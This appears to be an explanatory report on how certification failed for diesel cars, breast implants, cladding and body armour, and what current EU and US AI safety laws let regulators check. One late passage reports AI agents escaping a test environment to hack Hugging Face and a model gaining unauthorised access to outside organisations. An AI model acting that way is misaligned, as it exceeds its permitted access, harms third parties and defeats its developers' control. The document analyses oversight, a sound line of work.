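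High emissions on the road did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because a car without cheating software may also pollute more on steep hills or under hard acceleration than in a gentle laboratory test. ICCT (2015) found that European diesels' official emissions had fallen without a similar fall on the road, and distinguished Volkswagen's illegal software from makers' use of legal loopholes. The road study gave the Environmental Protection Agency and its Californian counterpart reason to demand an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

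By then, the company had installed the software in nearly half a million cars in the United States, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). The university's award comes to about 14 cents per car, so the cost of road testing can hardly explain why the cheating lasted from the 2009 to the 2015 models.

Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all car makers that it would add checks for such software to its testing, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). In Europe, a working group set up by the European Commission was already preparing before the scandal to add road tests to the approval of new models (ICCT, 2014). Road tests are harder for software to recognise than laboratory tests, but it could still recognise them if the route, speeds and equipment were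 always the same. Regulators can make recognition harder by varying the test without announcing how.

### Implants made with the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. European law required PIP to involve a certifier before selling the implants, so PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, the procedures and records a factory uses to control what it makes. An auditor can find excellent written procedures at a factory that fills its products with a different material.

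The French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received the implants in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

Her argument is plausible, because such a check needs only arithmetic. A factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of silicone, needs 30 tonnes of the approved material. If its invoices show that it bought only 5 tonnes, an auditor can tell without laboratory tests that something is wrong. The maker could forge invoices, but it would then need a supplier's help or have to hope that nobody checked with the supplier.

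The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the law required. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the implants or look at the maker's business records. But if the certifier had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a certifier at fault had to compensate them. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, Palmer and Campbell (2017) noted that this returned the question of direct liability to the national courts.

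Under the ruling, a certifier had to act on evidence of a fault but did not have to look where it would most likely find such evidence. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether certifiers still needed to visit factories without warning.

The court was interpreting a 1993 directive. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted about seven weeks after the judgment, requires certifiers of high-risk devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test a sample of what the factory makes. This would make PIP's method riskier, but if a certifier makes only the minimum number of visits, a maker that cheats for two years has roughly a 40 per cent chance of an unannounced visit in that time. The maker also still chooses and pays its certifier, as the plants in Gujarat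 once did.

### Fire tests that customers did not see

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The public inquiry found that the fire spread so fast mainly because of the building's new cladding. The cladding panels had 3 millimetres of polyethylene, which acted as fuel, between two thin sheets of aluminium. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examined how such a product came to be sold with a certificate.

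Arconic, the French company that made the panels, sold them as flat sheets. Specialist firms either riveted them flat to a frame or folded them into shallow boxes, called cassettes, and hung them on rails. Grenfell Tower had cassettes. Arconic's fire tests had shown by 2005 that the panels burned far more dangerously as cassettes than when riveted, but the company did not give those results to the British Board of Agrément, the commercial body that certified the product in January 2008. In April 2014 Arconic sent the certificate to the cladding contractor at Grenfell to support using the panels there, and the contractor passed it to the main builder and the architects.

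Arconic had previously applied test results to products they did not cover. In 1997 a British laboratory tested an earlier panel with a different coating and type of polyethylene, and stated that the results applied only to the specimens tested. In July 2006, almost eleven years before the fire, Colin Southgate, who sold the panels in Britain, warned senior colleagues that the old certificate did not cover the current product. He admitted that the company had given customers certificates for other products to see if that would keep them happy, and he worried that it was misleading the market.

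Insulation makers misused tests in other ways. Celotex, which supplied most of the tower's insulation, passed a large fire test in 2014 with a wall that included extra fire-resistant boards, then left the boards out of its description of the wall. Kingspan, whose product made up a small part of the insulation, relied for years on a 2005 test of an earlier version of the product, even though later tests of the current version had gone badly. In both cases, a customer who asked for evidence could receive a genuine test result and still be misled about what the test had shown.

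The police and the Inquiry had powers that an architect or building inspector lacks, and even they struggled to see Arconic's files. The company argued that a French law prevented it from disclosing many of the documents. The police obtained them from its offices in France with two European Investigation Orders, in 2017 and 2019. Three important witnesses in France and Germany refused to give oral evidence, and the Inquiry had no legal means to compel them. It still reached firm conclusions because people had written so much down at the time.

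In 2018 the government made its first change to the law, banning combustible materials from the outer walls of new high-rise homes in England. The ban largely avoided the problem of trusting certificates. It is easier to enforce than a requirement that the whole wall resist fire, although a regulator still needs a reliable test of which materials are combustible.

The Inquiry went further, recommending that a new construction regulator issue the certificates and that makers have to give it a product's full testing history. Customers would have a right to the results that support a maker's claims about fire. The regulator's access would be much more useful, because a maker can support a claim with one pass and say nothing about its failures. If a wall would pass a fire test one time in five, a maker that pays for ten tests has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to show its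 customers. Only the full history would reveal the other attempts, and the regulator would need to compare it with the laboratories' records to check that it was complete. An AI developer that published only the safety tests its model passed could create the same false impression.

### Armour that weakened with wear

The National Institute of Justice, part of the US Department of Justice, sets a voluntary standard for police body armour. By 2005, more than 260 of the models that met its standards contained Zylon, a very strong synthetic fibre. They had passed because laboratories fired at new vests. In the summer of 2003, a bullet went through a police officer's Zylon vest in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania, and seriously injured him. It was the first reported case of compliant armour apparently failing to stop a bullet it should have stopped.

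The National Institute of Justice collected used vests from police forces and fired six shots at each. According to its *Third Status Report to the Attorney General on Body Armor Safety Initiative* (2005), bullets penetrated 60 of the 103 vests (58 per cent). Another 39 stopped the bullets but allowed too deep a dent in the clay that stood in for the wearer's body. Only four met every requirement for a new vest.

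Officers had no good way to tell which vests would fail. NIJ tested 75 vests in a second, broader round. Bullets penetrated 66 per cent of those less than five years old, within the usual warranty period, and 67 per cent of those just beyond it. Vests with light or moderate wear failed about as often (60 per cent) as those with significant wear (56 per cent). The most worn vests failed more often, at 74 per cent, but NIJ found no clear link between how a vest looked and how well it worked.

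The 58 per cent failure rate is not a good estimate for all Zylon vests in use. NIJ chose the first 28 vests as likely worst cases. It had hoped to test nearly 500 in the second round but obtained only 75, partly because makers were already replacing them. It also did not run the same tests on worn vests made only of other fibres, so the results alone cannot show how much of the damage was specific to Zylon. Other evidence makes Zylon the likely cause. None of the four vests with Zylon in less than 15 per cent of their layers let a bullet through, compared with 48 of the 71 that had more, and laboratory work linked moisture and light to the breakdown of the fibre. Because weakened armour was better than none, NIJ still advised officers to wear their Zylon vests until they had replacements.

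Some of the industry may have known much earlier. Toyobo, the maker of Zylon, had reported in a technical bulletin revised in 2001 that heat, humidity and light weakened the fibre. The American government alleged that Toyobo had known since at least 2001 that this degradation made the vests unfit for use, but had continued to promote the fibre for them. Toyobo paid $66 million to settle the claims, according to the US Department of Justice's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*. According to the law firm Beasley Allen, the allegations originally came from Aaron Westrick, a former employee of a Zylon vest manufacturer. A settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but because the bulletin was public, at least part of the warning was available before the Forest Hills shooting.

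In August 2005 NIJ began requiring evidence that a vest would keep performing throughout its warranty period. Instead of submitting this evidence, a maker could have a senior officer certify that the company had it and would hand it over on demand. But NIJ planned random checks and could remove a model from its list of compliant armour if the evidence was poor.

A new standard in 2008 added a test meant to reproduce the effects of wear. Laboratories expose the vests to heat and humidity and tumble them for ten days before firing at them. To choose the conditions, Forster, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Development of Soft Armor Conditioning Protocols for NIJ Standard–0101.06*, assumed that an officer wears a vest for 2,000 hours a year over five years, at about 35 °C. Chemical reactions roughly double in speed for every 10 °C rise in temperature. At 65 °C they would go eight times as fast,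 so reproducing 10,000 hours of wear would take 1,250 hours, or about seven and a half weeks.

By the same rule, the ten-day test represents only about 1,900 hours, or slightly less than a year of wear. But the rule may not hold for solid fibres, and it leaves out the damage from tumbling. Forster and colleagues therefore called the procedure a "challenge test" and said it could not predict how long a vest would last. They found that it badly damaged designs that had failed in the field but not designs known to be good. The test conditions matter, because in an earlier experiment no bullet penetrated artificially aged vests of the Forest Hills type.

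### Which checks would have worked?

The checks that exposed these products, or that regulators later adopted, differ in how many of the four failures they could have caught. The answers in the table are judgements made with hindsight.

| | Measurement in ordinary use | Unannounced samples from the factory | Access to the maker's failed tests | Retesting after years of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
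| Volkswagen diesels | Yes | No, if samples took the usual laboratory test | Only if the maker had recorded its own road tests | No, if cars took the usual laboratory test |
| PIP implants | No | Yes, if someone analysed the silicone | Unlikely, but purchase records could have helped | Yes, but only on implants that surgeons had removed |
| Grenfell cladding | No, short of a fire | Only if someone tested the panels as cassettes | Yes | Only if someone tested the panels as cassettes |
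| Zylon armour | No, short of a shooting | No, because the vests were good when new | Probably, if the makers had tested aged vests | Yes |

No single physical test works in every case. Road measurement exposed Volkswagen's cheating because a car emits the pollution that the rule limits whenever someone drives it. But nobody learns whether cladding or armour protects people until there is a fire or a shooting, so an inspector has to recreate the emergency and choose the right version of it. Yearly tests of a riveted panel from Grenfell's supplier, for example, would have kept giving reassuring results.

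Access to records looks the most widely useful, provided that it covers more than failed tests. Volkswagen's engine settings, PIP's invoices, Arconic's fire tests and Toyobo's data on its fibre were all company records that showed the problem or could have led an auditor to it. But an auditor who asked only for failed tests might have learned nothing about PIP, since a maker that knows it is using the wrong material has no reason to test it. Makers can also respond to a disclosure rule by running fewer tests or writing less down. Requiring them to run certain tests, as well as disclose the results, would limit how far they could cut testing.

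Unannounced sampling is useful, although it would have missed three of the four failures unless the inspectors had also changed the test. Since 2010, inspectors have visited armour factories without warning, chosen two newly made vests of each model and sent them for testing. A maker that refuses loses its place on the list of compliant products. The National Institute of Justice's *Ballistic Body Armor* (2013) reports that inspectors had 222 models tested in the first two years. Bullets penetrated the samples of five models more than once, and makers replaced over 1,750 vests. Inspectors also found eight models with major changes in construction that could have affected protection, including one with fewer or more layers than the approved design and one with covers that let in water. Testing two vests is enough to reveal a change to the whole production line but, like NIOSH's testing of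 ten respirators, can easily miss an occasional bad one.

### What investigations of failures cannot show

Investigators start with products that failed, so they cannot say how often certified products fail. The Forest Hills vest was one of many, and NIJ credits body armour with saving more than 3,100 officers since the mid-1970s. Governments hold public inquiries into cladding only after it catches fire. Four well-documented scandals could therefore occur under a certification system that nearly always works or one that often fails unnoticed.

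Failures are more likely to go unnoticed when the harm is hard to trace. A bullet through a vest leads to an investigation, but extra pollution from a car does not reveal the engine settings that caused it. Five years after the Volkswagen scandal, ICCT (2020) still listed as unknown whether other cheating software remained undiscovered.

Hindsight also makes warnings look more useful than they were. Southgate's email seems damning now, but salesmen at companies with safe products may worry too. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 certified products are dangerous, and that there are internal warnings for 9 of the dangerous products and 99 of the 990 safe ones. An investigator who studies only the failures will find a warning in 90 per cent of cases and may conclude that regulators should act on every warning. But a regulator who did so would investigate 108 products, of which only 9, or about 8 per cent,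 were dangerous. That might still be worthwhile if a quick test could clear the 99 safe products, but not if the only remedy were to take all 108 off the market.

The armour inspections avoid some of these problems because inspectors choose models without waiting for someone to get hurt. Their results can therefore be used to estimate a rough failure rate. About 2 per cent of models had multiple penetrations, and nearly 4 per cent had major construction changes. These figures apply only to new vests from makers that had agreed to surprise visits. To estimate how many vests still work after several years, NIJ would need a random sample of vests that officers were wearing, which it tried and failed to get in 2005.

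## What AI safety laws let a regulator see

An official enforcing an AI safety law may want to know whether a developer has written the required document, whether the document is adequate, whether the developer does what it describes, and whether the model is safe. Each question is harder to answer than the one before. The European Union and three American states now have laws for frontier developers, and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The table gives an assessment of which questions an official can answer under each of the main duties. "Partly" means the official has some evidence but no settled standard for judging it.

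| Duty | Where it applies | Does the document exist? | Is it adequate? | Does the developer follow it? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California, New York, Illinois | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Publish a report on each new model | California, New York, Illinois | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Report serious incidents | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Only if the developer files a report | Partly | No | No |
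| Test the model and record the tests | EU | Yes | Partly | Yes, from the records | Partly |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the audit is sound | No |
| Arrange an independent assessment | White House accord | No | No | No | No |

### Europe's duties and the Code of Practice

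The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose failures could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies that provide such models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to run and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

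Of the duties in these laws, the duty to mitigate systemic risks comes closest to requiring a safe model, but the article does not specify how much risk is acceptable. An official can count the tests a developer ran and read the results, but experts may honestly disagree about whether those tests reflect the state of the art or whether the remaining risk is too high.

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds detail for the few companies with models in the systemic-risk class. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories may use it to show that they comply with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that follows neither the code nor the standard must show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means. Who has the burden of proof matters a great deal when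 safety is hard to observe, and a company cannot avoid that burden by refusing to sign.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must write a safety framework before they release a model. In it, they must specify what will trigger an evaluation, which categories of risk they consider, how they will mitigate those risks and who is responsible. An official can read the framework to check that it covers each of these points.

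The code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes two exemptions. A company may skip the evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption relies partly on comparing benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores may behave differently under attack. The second could apply often if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

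The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand the documents that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The company must supply them, and it is responsible for the answers even if its lawyers write them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system, because without reliable information the office cannot assess whether a company is meeting its other duties.

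If the answers are insufficient, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Draft procedural rules would give more detail on this access and cover model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that host the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, and can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

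The Commission's power to test AI models goes much further than NHTSA's power over a motorcyclist's helmet on the road, but it resembles NHTSA's power over helmet makers. NHTSA, however, has a test with a pass mark, and the Commission has no equivalent for AI models. It can run any test it likes on a model, but the company can reply that the test measures the wrong thing.

### Three American states

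California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft or tampering, and govern themselves. They must review the framework every year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

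The evidence of whether a developer follows its framework is in the developer's own files. Developers may also redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redactions will be necessary, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards would help someone trying to defeat them, but a reader cannot tell whether a particular redaction is necessary or just convenient for the developer.

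The bill became weaker in the legislature. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause harm. The state may therefore not learn of near misses in those categories, which would be the most useful warnings before a disaster. The amendments also made assessments of internal use confidential, so the state receives a summary and the public receives nothing. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which could matter because a contractor who tests a model may know that a published claim about it is false. In the Zylon vest case, the allegations originally came from a former employee of a manufacturer.

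New York's RAISE Act shows how little some transparency duties reveal. It requires every frontier developer to publish a report with each new model, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists what the report must contain:

- the developer's website
- a way to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
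- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

An official could check the whole list in a few minutes but would learn almost nothing about the model's safety. Large developers must also publish their safety protocols, which is more useful. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

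Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must also have an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Act the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a broader move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work as intended.

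The audit should help show whether a developer follows its framework, which the Californian and New York laws mostly leave the developer to report. It is less likely to show whether the framework is any good. A compliance audit compares what a firm does with what it is supposed to do, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of a company that was filling breast implants with the wrong silicone.

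The developer also hires the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. According to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5, late amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, in response to concerns from several parties, including the AI developer Anthropic. A developer can help lawmakers decide what an auditor needs to see, but it also has an interest in limiting that access.

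### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers intend) and to make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator is to assess them as well, and a committee of independent board members is to receive the reports.

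This looks like a sensible way to organise a company, and the outside assessment covers whether controls work as well as whether they exist. But the accord gives an official nothing to check, and the reports go to the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves.

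The accord also has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the president himself called the approach "self-policing". A company that falsely told its customers it had kept the accord might still break ordinary laws against deceptive business practices. Those laws applied before the accord, though its promises may give a regulator more to compare with the company's conduct. The accord's text acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

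### Powers and penalties

The binding laws differ much more in their powers and penalties than in the documents they require.

| | Information the authority can get | Testing or restricting a model | Maximum penalty | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and answers on demand | Both | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Punishable if made to the Commission |
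| California SB 53 | Incident reports and confidential risk summaries | Apparently neither | $1 million per violation | Banned |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports | Apparently neither | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Banned |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reports, with yearly audits from 2028 | Apparently neither | $3 million per violation | Probably banned, since the law largely follows the other two |

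*Article 101* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses a request for information, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, or denies the Commission access to a model. The higher maximum of 7 per cent that Fryer mentioned is for other breaches of the Act. The Commission must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, which the Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase.

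California and New York both cut their penalties by 90%. California's legislature reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the amended version allows $1 million and $3 million. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the state's act.

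The cuts matter for the developer in the earlier example, which could save $5 million by leaving out a hidden protection. Even if detection is certain, a $1 million fine deters it only if the state can count at least five separate violations. If the probability of detection is 0.02, the state would need to count at least 250 violations.

In the European Union, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. Even a 2 per cent chance of paying it costs the developer €6 million on average, slightly more than a protection costing €5 million. The Commission would not impose the maximum for every breach, since it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. But the European penalty grows with the developer's turnover, unlike the American ones. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer in California's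 "large" class and 0.01 per cent for one with revenue of $10 billion.

Large developers may obey the state laws anyway, because a public finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could cost it far more in lost business than the fine would. This deterrent depends on someone being able to prove the lie.

### Why a false statement is easier to prove

Suppose a developer says in its framework that it tests every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and will not release one that completes more than three of ten trial attacks. The developer releases a model and states that it followed the framework, but the test logs show that the model completed five of the attacks, or that the tests began a week after the release. An official who has the logs can prove the statement false without knowing whether the model is dangerous, or even whether trial attacks are a good measure of danger.

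To prove that the model was unsafe, the official would need an agreed limit on risk, a test that measured the risk, and an answer to the developer's experts, who know the model better than anyone in government. None of the three state laws appears to make releasing an unsafe model a violation in itself, so their officials don't have to prove that a model was unsafe, but they also have no remedy when a developer honestly releases a dangerous one.

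A ban on false statements therefore raises some of the probabilities that determine the chance of detection. Comparing a statement with a log is more likely to reveal a breach than an unreliable safety test is, and the result is more likely to survive a challenge in court. The ban does not make anyone more likely to look at the log. The Commission can demand it, and an Illinois auditor may see it, but California's emergency office receives only the developer's own summary.

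California bars a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it complies with its framework, as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The word "materially" excludes trivial errors. The law also exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a false statement by a sincere executive who never checked the facts could still break the law.

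"Misleading" may be the most useful word in the provision, because a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Celotex, for example, ran a genuine fire test but described the wall incompletely. An AI developer could similarly report a real test result without disclosing that it had switched on a filter its customers would not have.

The European provision goes further by covering incomplete answers as well as false ones, but it applies only to information that a company supplies to the Commission. A false claim on a developer's website is not automatically a breach, but the Commission can ask the developer whether the claim is true and demand the records behind it. The developer must then admit the error or risk a fine by repeating the claim to the Commission.

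All of this works best for statements about what a developer did. If a developer writes that it believes its model poses little risk of catastrophe, an official has to show that the developer did not believe this or had no reasonable grounds to. Internal messages may settle the first point, as emails did for much of the Grenfell inquiry, but arguing the second means returning to the scientific dispute that the ban was supposed to avoid.

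Vague promises cause a similar problem. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that can both find software flaws and work unaided for long periods. A new model can clearly find flaws, but the developer releases it without the safeguards, saying it cannot work unaided for long. Unless the framework defines "long", an official may be unable to prove that the developer broke its promise.

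### Does disclosure produce only paperwork?

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) asked whether a law centred on disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. It scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. The score depends on which principles are chosen, so a low one is not evidence that the law will fail. But the worry about relying on disclosure is reasonable, because a developer can employ people to write frameworks, update them every year and file every report on time while its engineers carry on as before. Under Holmström and Milgrom's model, this paperwork could even take effort away from safety work if the same engineers have to do both.

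A published statement can later be used against the company that made it. Similarly, NHTSA's 2011 helmet label made false labels easier to recognise, though it did not make any helmet stronger. A developer that only says it takes safety seriously has committed itself to nothing, but if it has to name its tests and the results that would stop a release, others can show when it has not done what it said.

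Developers can respond to the ban on misleading statements by saying less. One objection in the LessWrong discussion of SB 53 was that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, because a court might find what they say misleading. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which are optional, but less for the framework, which the law requires. Even in the framework, a developer can make the weakest promise that covers the required subject, and its lawyers will probably advise it to do so.

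I think the reply succeeds only where the law also requires statements specific enough to be false and lets someone compare them with the developer's records. New York's list of seven items is specific but mostly irrelevant to safety. California requires developers to address the right subjects but lets them decide how precisely to answer, and it gives officials little access to the records. Illinois adds an auditor who can make the comparison. The EU gives its officials the power to make it themselves, so the first use of that power is worth following closely.

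### The Commission's first requests

The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Until then, its AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", informal exchanges in which developers explained and improved their practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that these dialogues remain its first choice, and that it can use its formal powers when they are not enough.

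The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August.

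The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which has caused some confusion about whether companies must answer. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about AI systems under the office's direct supervision, though it can be fined for a false reply. But the August requests went to providers of general-purpose models, who must supply the information under Article 91 and can be fined for refusing.

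There were two sets of requests. The first went to more than thirty companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law. This kind of requirement is the easiest to enforce because anyone can see that a summary is missing. The second set concerned safety: how developers secure their models, whether outsiders evaluate those models, and how the companies monitor use after release. The Commission has not published a list of the recipients.

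Two of them were OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. During the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent its requests.

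That is a small example of what the binding power adds. A company that receives a request under Article 91 has to answer the official's questions and can be fined for leaving something out, whereas a company that discloses voluntarily chooses which questions to answer.

The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), although some news reports already called them one. Accounts of the requests published between August and early December describe possible fines but report none. New York and Illinois could not have penalised anyone by then because their laws had not taken effect.

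The Commission may also struggle to assess the answers. It said in a parliamentary reply that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler reports that it has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A whistleblower who can tell the Commission which document to ask for may be more useful than several extra engineers.

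A legal dispute could limit the effort. Some lawyers say that the Act covers only models on the market, so it may not cover the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. The Act's definition supports them, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the office would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which reported the remark, called this a broad interpretation that might lead to the first court battles.

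The text also gives the Commission some support, because Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, not only from its sale or use. But that duty applies to general-purpose models, and a prototype that never goes on sale may not count as one. If the courts agree with the sceptics, the Commission could still question a developer about the models it sells, but it might have no right to the records of a dangerous model that the developer kept for itself.

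## Tests of deployed AI systems from outside

Anyone who can use an AI system can test it without the Commission's legal powers and usually without asking the developer. These testers have black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's internals or the developer's records.

Outside tests are good at proving that a failure exists. If a developer claims that its chatbot never helps with cyberattacks, one transcript of it doing so refutes the claim, and other people can try the same prompt. Proving that no failure exists is much harder. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers in that time. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, so the calculation sets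 no upper limit on the rate under deliberate misuse.

Outsiders can also check simple public duties, such as posting a notice or marking an image as artificial. These should be the easiest AI rules to enforce, but New York City has struggled with one of them.

### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to arrange a yearly bias audit of certain software they use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" and requires it to include a test for disparate impact (unequal effects on people of different sex, race or ethnicity).

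The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination and deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 has met its duty under this law, though it may be breaking others.

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large check on whether employers obeyed. A group of 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, acting as job seekers and spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then verified the results and asked employers for corrections. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).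 Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The researchers could not show that any particular employer among the 95 per cent with no posted audit was breaking the law. An employer might have posted no audit because it does not use such software, or because it uses the software in a way the law does not cover. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Of two employers that buy the same product, only one may need an audit, because the requirement depends on how recruiters use the score, and nobody outside the office can see that.

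Other possible explanations were wholly or partly innocent. Some employers may have sent their notices by email, put the audit where the students did not find it, never heard of the law, or still been looking for an auditor. Others may have had an audit and hidden it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The researchers called this "null compliance" because they could not tell from a missing document whether the employer had to publish one.

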